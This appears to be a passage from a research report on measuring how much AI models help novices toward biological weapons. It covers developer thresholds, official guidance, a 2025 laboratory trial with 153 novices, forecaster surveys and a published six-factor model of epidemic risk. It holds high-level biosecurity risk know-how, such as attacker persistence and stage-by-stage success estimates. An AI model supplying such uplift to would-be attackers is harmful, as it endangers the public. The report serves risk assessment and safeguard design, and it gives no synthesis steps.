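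Test results do not automatically determine decisions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said in advance which results it would consider notable. In the protocol trial, the threshold was an average below 1.8 critical failures, and the actual average was 4.3. Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and the median was 2. The sign of CB-2 would be at least a third of the experts giving a 4, and none did.

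For CB-1, one test was well short of its mark and another just reached it. Anthropic has since said it is hard to be fully certain whether its models are past CB-1, and it "conservatively" treats them as though they are. It has decided that Mythos 5.1 is not past CB-2, mainly because the model's original ideas are weak, its strategic judgment is poor, and it makes mistakes that take expertise to catch.

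*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2. Its main criticism is that the decision depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0. With so few ratings, the result can depend as much on which experts were chosen as on the model. The reviewers also found no sign that outside organizations had checked this part of the assessment.

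Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 too, but asks what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether a model came close to that score.

For novel weapons, Anthropic's August report estimates the probability of some of the stages that the thresholds leave out. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. The overall range Mowshowitz cites is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such actors.

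The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so even a model that doubled the chance of success would change the estimate by much less than its uncertainty. Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are too low, especially the chance that a capable state would attempt an attack it believed would succeed. If he is right, the attempt rate depends partly on how much models help, and better scores on written plans would matter more than multiplying the inputs would indicate.

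### What the official guidance asks for

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a draft set of voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST released this second public draft for comment in January 2025, basing it partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked later that month.

NIST's draft focuses on marginal risk, and its approach resembles the chain of stages used in this report. It notes that attackers may already have better tools, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can do. It also warns that cheap early tests can suggest dangerous abilities that more realistic tests do not confirm. But NIST acknowledges that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical, which is one reason so many trials end with a written plan.

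The draft sets seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the company manages it. Under these objectives, developers should measure the risk before release and keep watching for misuse afterwards. According to the draft, even a developer that follows all of this guidance cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse its model.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about estimates. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop scenarios for severe risks, including biological weapons, and to model how the harm could occur. They also agree to estimate the harm's probability and severity, either numerically or qualitatively. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can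 enforce them from August 2026. Anthropic lists the Code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

Under the Code, a trial that scores attack plans can be only part of the evidence, because a company must also consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Companies may still define their risk levels by capability, and the Code does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

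### Acting before anyone has shown harm

A developer can reasonably reply that it need not show that harm is likely before adding safeguards, because it can later relax an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an epidemic. It also has to decide on safeguards by the time it releases the model. Evidence from real attacks would come too late, and trials that follow people through months of laboratory work may take longer than the gap between models. If fatal mistakes in the plans can disappear as suddenly as the illustration above suggests, a developer that waits for the first flawless plan would have little time to respond.

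Anthropic has applied this reasoning to CB-2 as well. It restricted access to advanced biology in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold. Its latest release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

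Under this approach, researchers with legitimate questions have to apply for access or accept refusals. Without some estimate of the risk, it is also hard to judge whether the restrictions are justified or when to loosen them.

Precaution can also reduce the evidence available. Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. It may also skip uplift trials for models that are not its most advanced, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort on a decision already made, but it leaves outsiders with less information about how much newer models help novices.

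## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials that score written plans don't measure practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to see how much AI models would help them with it. Participants with models were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than participants with only the internet. This surprised many experts, because models already outscored virologists on written tests.

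### Scores on screen

Much of the concern came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark on troubleshooting difficult laboratory procedures. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the questions often include images or depend on tacit knowledge, and the answers are not supposed to be available online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR, which evaluates AI models and worked with Active Site on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94% of virologists.

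Such a score doesn't show how well a beginner would do with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Some participants could choose among leading models, including o3, while the controls had only the internet.

Novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as controls, with accuracy of over 17% compared with about 5%. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure.

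On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, against 22.2% for experts. These scores look low partly because a test-taker has to pick out every true statement in a list to get a question right. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten novices answered the written and multiple-choice questions, each taking many of them.

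The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Deferring makes sense when the model is usually right, but a novice who defers to a wrong answer in a laboratory can lose days of work.

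Participants did no better with models on one set of tasks, a long design problem in virology, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the main thing a model could have helped with. The result is uncertain because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer. Refusals were otherwise a minor obstacle, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

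### How the laboratory trial worked

Active Site recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper reporting the trial, 81% were undergraduates and half were studying biological subjects. So "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience who may well know some biology.

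An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. This avoided the problem RAND's 2024 study had with refusals.

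The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools on the group's devices and network. Four people in the group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

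The researchers chose their main measure, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used a model. The participants did know, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind.

### What it found

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about 76% of the time.

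| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that is significant on its own (P = 0.025). But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result could easily be luck.

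In the internet group, 55.3% managed cell culture without a mentor or a model. The researchers had expected it to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that people can learn some supposedly tacit skills in weeks.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also analyzed all five tasks together in a statistical model that accounted for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this type by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

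The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped people get started and get further, even if few of them finished.

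People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier use did not predict success at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### The forecasts, and what a small trial can rule out

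Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
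| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The estimates of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists overestimated the novices the most, with or without a model, possibly because experts forget how hard their routine work is for beginners. The difference between the groups is uncertain, however, because there were only 17 virologists.

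The researchers also overestimated how many participants would finish the core tasks. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This chance, called statistical power, shrinks when successes are rare, and only nine people in the trial finished. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

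The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, which would double the odds of completion. It had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17.5%. The main result is therefore compatible with models nearly doubling the completion rate, having no effect on it, or lowering it.

The result is much harder to reconcile with the median forecast. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The trial can rule out the large effect that many people expected from the benchmarks, but not a moderate one.

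Multiplying separate success rates underestimates how many people completed everything, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced virus needed only DNA assembly to complete everything. If success at virus production and DNA assembly were unrelated, about 2.8% of the model group and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed everything. The actual rates were two to three times as high. The multiplied figures also put the model group slightly ahead, when it was slightly behind.

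Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to use the result to reassess the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given that fivefold difference, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Presumably they thought that other stages would still stop most attempts, or that much of the risk did not depend on novices.

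### Where participants went wrong

Some people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops novices, while others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of DNA assembly, the one task on which the model group did worse. They went through the group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had failed.

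The task started on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. These choices need no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with them.

The original coding counted a request for materials as correct if the right pieces were anywhere in it, and many people asked for several pieces at once. By this measure, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. This made it look as though the other 44 had known what to do but been unable to do it. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

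| Stage (model group only) | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not recorded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the hands-on stage | 21% | Up to 41% |

Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 were working from a design that could not have succeeded, however skilled they were in the laboratory. Poor hand skills, bad luck or other laboratory mistakes could explain the failures of the other 17, who had a workable design. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, and the trial's paper also reports that they frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

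The 41% is an upper estimate of novices' hand skill, because people who found a workable design were probably more careful or knowledgeable than the rest and may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those with a faulty design would have done with a good one.

Still, we can roughly estimate the effect of better advice. If all 60 people had started with a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group, or an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 0.85. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the less successful planners were just as skilled at the lab work as the others. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

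The reanalysis is less informative about why the model group failed to beat the internet group, because its recount covers only people with models. Some of the internet group presumably chose unworkable designs too. Without the same count for that group, it isn't clear whether the models led people into more of these mistakes or just failed to prevent them.

### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write many of them. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That is a reasonable inference from better advice, but it is not a measurement of what people with 2026 models can do in a laboratory.

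The forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect higher completion rates. If a large share of the failures came from wrong answers to questions a computer can answer, progress could be much quicker than if they had all come from poor manual skill.

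But other difficulties may remain. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company benchmark published in September, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice may not know what hint to give.

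These scores are not directly comparable with the trial's results. The projects came from drug discovery and genomics, where the decisions are probably harder than those in the novices' tasks, and the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice. However, trained scientists seem to meet a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

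Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be more useful than any of this indirect evidence. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study and would like to extend it to people with more training. Later trials will be easier to interpret because the first one measured what novices can do with the internet alone. Next time, the researchers could record which design each participant in both groups used, so that they can separate bad advice from poor technique without a second investigation.

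### What the trial left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already fully equipped and stocked, so they did not have to obtain materials, find premises or pay for anything. They did the tasks as separate exercises, and the researchers supplied what they needed for virus production, so nobody had to make the product of one task work in the next. The DNA assembly task was simpler than much real work of this type, and the virus was easy to produce.

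For these reasons, the trial is a poor guide to how many novices could complete a whole project by themselves. Even the 5% or 7% who finished the core tasks showed only that they could do each part under favourable conditions. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, they had no reason to hide their work. The trial did not test intent, defences or the damage an attack would do, and it could not test safeguards because the classifiers were off.

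Other features of the trial could make it understate the risk. Participants had at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study outside their sessions, while a determined attacker could continue for months or years. Most participants were students earning an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. An attacker might practise with the models for longer, combine them with specialized biology software, or start with more training.

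Leaving out the purchase of materials raises everyone's success rate, but it could raise or lower the measured uplift, depending on how much models would have helped with that stage. An assessor therefore can't correct for the missing stages simply by scaling the 1.42 up or down.

A much smaller study shows some of the same problems. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in this kind of laboratory attempt a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model would still occur about a quarter of the time.

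After a second attempt, the total was four of five with the model and two or three of five without it (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that observing how a model helps or misleads people is more useful than seeking statistical significance with small groups. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

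They also recommend choosing a procedure that very few people can complete without AI, which leaves room for AI to raise the success rate. But if the procedure is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, as happened in Active Site's trial, a trial needs many more participants or has to rely on measures of partial progress.

### Cost and timing

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, and concludes that money is not the main obstacle to more trials. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but most benchmarks now become too easy within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use costs little. METR thinks people who can organize such a study are scarcer than money. This trial took four people more than a year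 of dedicated work.

The timing problem is harder to fix, because companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis took almost nine months more. The most important finding of the reanalysis about the 2025 models was that newer models had by then stopped making some of the same mistakes.

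METR proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything about practical work. Benchmarks would continue to cover the models released between trials. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, although some difficult ones still do.

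Under this plan, a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months before a trial showed that its safeguards were too weak. METR accepts this risk when misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards, but not for a model whose release can't be reversed, which would include one that people can download and keep.

Trials of other threats will also be harder to run. The 2025 trial tested novices on established procedures, where success is easy to define. To test whether models help teams of experts develop something new, researchers have to recruit those experts, decide what counts as success and make sure the study doesn't produce something dangerous. METR wants pilot studies of this kind to start now.

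METR also warns against treating the result of even a good trial as final, since participants may not get the best performance out of a model and others may later build better tools around it. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and a company that already runs them can also find out how often they refuse legitimate scientific questions.

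## A published model that turns a trial result into expected deaths

If a future trial found that AI did help novices in the laboratory, someone would still have to judge how much more likely an attack had become. In a 2025 report for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Righetti tries to do this for the lone-wolf epidemic discussed earlier. He concludes that if AI systems passed two specified tests, the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths might rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many years, nearly all with no deaths from such an epidemic and a few with a very large number.

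Few people have attempted this kind of conversion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes Righetti's report in a short list of efforts to quantify AI risk and describes the field as nascent.

### The six factors

Righetti multiplies six factors:

*expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

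| Factor | Definition | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police interference | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as the risk of detection | Medium |
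| Share who try | Share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus into a weapon | Low |
| Chance of an epidemic | Chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people | Low |
| Deaths | Average number of deaths if an epidemic begins | High |

He estimates the first four factors separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates below), and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

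The number of people comes mostly from American degree and wealth statistics, which Righetti scales up to the world. The estimate of deaths draws on centuries of records of natural pandemics, so it assumes that a deliberate epidemic would be about as severe as a natural one.

The other four factors depend much more on judgement. For laboratory success, Righetti cites an earlier panel of 12 experts who gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. A later survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. He settled on 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, with a range of 0.1% to 4% for graduates.

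The share of people who try is even harder to estimate. Righetti's comparison with past plots suggests about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while his comparison with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, suggests about 0.1 per million people. Some forecasters gave rates so high that he suspects they misread the question. He chose 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.3 per million for PhDs. The public record is a weak check on these rates. For one toxin, there are about 0.3 public incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate of attempts is above 10 a year.

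Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three rough probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%), which gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check this number. Forecasters were split on one of the underlying questions, with many answers near each extreme, and he gives those answers little weight.

### How long attackers keep trying

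Righetti also estimates how long would-be attackers keep trying. Persistence affects laboratory success, because people who try for longer are more likely to succeed, but it is not a separate factor in the formula. Of those who spend at least one month, he estimates that 32% last three months, 16% last six months, 8% last a year and 4% last two years.

These figures combine case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, data on how lone terrorists prepared, and a survey of forecasters. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The estimates differ most for long efforts. The share who last a year is between 5% and 45% in his case studies, while forecasters estimated about 5%.

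Forecasters gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti combines these figures with their estimates of perseverance and finds that about 85% of successes come from people who work for at least six months, even though most people would have quit by then. To add many successes, AI would therefore have to help people within the first three to six months, which he considers a comparatively demanding requirement. AI could also keep people from giving up by showing them signs of progress, but his scenario doesn't include that effect.

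### The published table

The scenario, which Righetti calls "AI Lab & Ops Coach", assumes that AI helps with both laboratory work and operational planning, and that nobody has added new safeguards. His summary table gives these central values, where an arrow shows a change from the baseline to the scenario.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
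| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's table labels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which appears to be a mistake. In the body of the report, he calls the same factor a success rate and multiplies 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory by 65% to get about 22,000 who could also succeed outside it. The baseline total is about 0.17% a year on either reading, so it can't be used to tell which is right. In the scenario, the total is 1.4% if the row is the share who get through and 2.4% if it is the share who are stopped. The published figure is 1.05%, which is much closer to the first.

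The report also gives three different values for the two less-trained groups: 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in one sentence of the text. Calculating the totals by hand from the values in the detailed tables gives 0.16% and 1.1%, which are closest to the published results.

The remaining difference arises because Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying the central values. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer picked a value for each factor from its range and multiplied the values together. He reports the median, the result that half of the runs exceed.

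Multiplying the medians of several factors doesn't always give the median of their product. Suppose two unrelated factors are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Both medians are 2, and multiplying them gives 4. But the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, and their median is 9. Averages of unrelated factors do multiply. Here each factor averages 4, and the products average 16. Adding up the three groups causes a similar problem, because the sum of their medians may not be the median of the total.

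The gap is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.17% by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 deaths a year, more than double the published 2,000. In the scenario, the same method gives 34,000, compared with the published 14,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is close to an average, not a median. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and with the kind of skewed distribution he uses, the median would be about 1 million. Using 1 million gives about 1,700 and 14,000, close to his results.

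The headline figures, 2,000 and 14,000, are medians of many simulated estimates, whereas an expected number of deaths is normally an average. The width of Righetti's ranges suggests that the averages are roughly four times higher, because a few runs produce very large numbers. A decision-maker who wants to weigh the worst possibilities fully should therefore not treat the medians as averages.

### What drives the increase

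Multiplying the table's central values separately for each group shows where the risk comes from.

| Group | Annual chance at baseline | Share of total | Annual chance with AI help | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 70% | 0.24% | 18% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 23% | 0.87% | 63% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 8% | 0.26% | 19% |
| Total | 0.17% | | 1.38% | |

At baseline, PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted but account for most of the risk. With AI help, science graduates account for most of it, because their laboratory success rises 11-fold and the share who try doubles. Their contribution therefore rises 22-fold, while that of PhDs only doubles.

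The 10-point gain that a trial could measure is only one of the changes in the scenario. Righetti also assumes that an AI able to help graduates this much would help the other two groups, and that more people would try once they knew their chances were better. Adding the changes one at a time gives these totals:

| Changes included | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
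| Laboratory success also rises in the other two groups | 0.81% |
| The share who try also doubles among graduates and everyone else | 1.38% |

In this order, the trial result accounts for only a third of the increase, and the extra attempts account for nearly half. These shares depend on the order because the factors multiply. If the share who try doubled while nobody became more capable, the annual chance would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. Righetti emphasizes this interaction and warns that ignoring it could lead to a large underestimate. Because of the interaction, much of the headline increase also depends on a change in motivation, which no laboratory trial can measure. Three of his reviewers considered raising the share who try but judged this too speculative or otherwise unwarranted.

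The scenario keeps operational success the same even though AI is supposed to help with planning. Righetti reasons that only unusually capable graduates succeed in the laboratory today, and they are also likely to be good at avoiding other obstacles. With AI, less capable people would succeed in the laboratory too, and he assumes their lower ability roughly cancels out AI's help with planning.

PhDs matter at baseline because the model assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. Righetti argues that they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of success. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs tried at the same rate as graduates, the baseline risk would fall to about 0.06%, but the risk in the AI scenario would still be about 1.2%. AI would then multiply the risk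 by about 18 instead of 8. The assumption therefore has little effect on the estimated risk with AI but greatly changes the multiplier.

### The ranges and the reviewers

Righetti gives 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% for the scenario. The ranges for deaths are 146 to 35,000 for the baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 for the scenario. The overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the scenario, because most of the uncertain factors are the same in both calculations. If the true share of people who try is far below his estimate, for example, both results are too high. The size of the increase is therefore less uncertain than either total, although it still depends on the assumptions about who gains from AI and who decides to try.

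Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were a 0.1% chance of an epidemic per year and 2,000 expected deaths at baseline, and 0.6% and 8,000 in the scenario. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers towards his, so the agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap with each other.

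In the experts' own estimates, AI would increase the number of people capable of making a virus from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller rise than Righetti's, from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These are medians of separate answers, so they need not be consistent with each other. One reviewer complained of losing track while working through the stages.

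Righetti estimates an additional 12,000 expected deaths a year and values them at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. He argues that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The number of deaths meets that definition more clearly than the dollar figure does. He thinks a risk of this size calls for targeted safeguards, and that governments should weigh it against other public health priorities.

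### How far the trials are from the scenario

The laboratory part of the scenario depends on a hypothetical trial in early 2026 with 100 science graduates. They would have three months and $100,000 to make a known virus, starting from scratch with access to a basic laboratory. One group would have the best AI systems available, without refusals, while the other would have the internet and AI from 2023. The scenario applies if AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

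In the 2025 trial with 153 novices, people with AI did 1.4 points worse on the main measure than people with only the internet. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so a 10-point gain on those tasks was unlikely with the AI models of mid-2025. The tasks were easier than the one in Righetti's hypothetical trial.

For the planning part, graduates have two weeks to write an attack plan, which must score an average of 7 out of 9 from judges chosen by the US national security community. In an earlier RAND exercise that Righetti cites, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5. Anthropic's later trials used different rubrics, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the biologists and teams in them still produced plans with serious gaps. None of these trials met either condition.

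A 10-point gain in the hypothetical trial might not mean a 10-point gain among attackers. Participants would have a financial reason to work for the full three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers would last that long. If only that third benefited, graduates' laboratory success rate would rise by about 3 points instead of 10, and the scenario's hand-calculated total would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. These lower figures could be too low if AI helped people succeed sooner or persuaded them to continue.

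### A larger survey, and the effect of safeguards

Righetti's estimates can also be compared with those from a larger survey. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark on which novices with AI had outscored experts. Superforecasters gave similar estimates.

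Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already reached it. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already about five times their baseline.

Later forecasts don't show such a jump. The 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed in connection with the 2025 trial also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event, even though AI had passed the benchmark by then. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because they were a different group answering a slightly different question, but it is a reason to doubt that people's answers to "what if AI could do this?" predict what they will believe once it can. The middle half of the later forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

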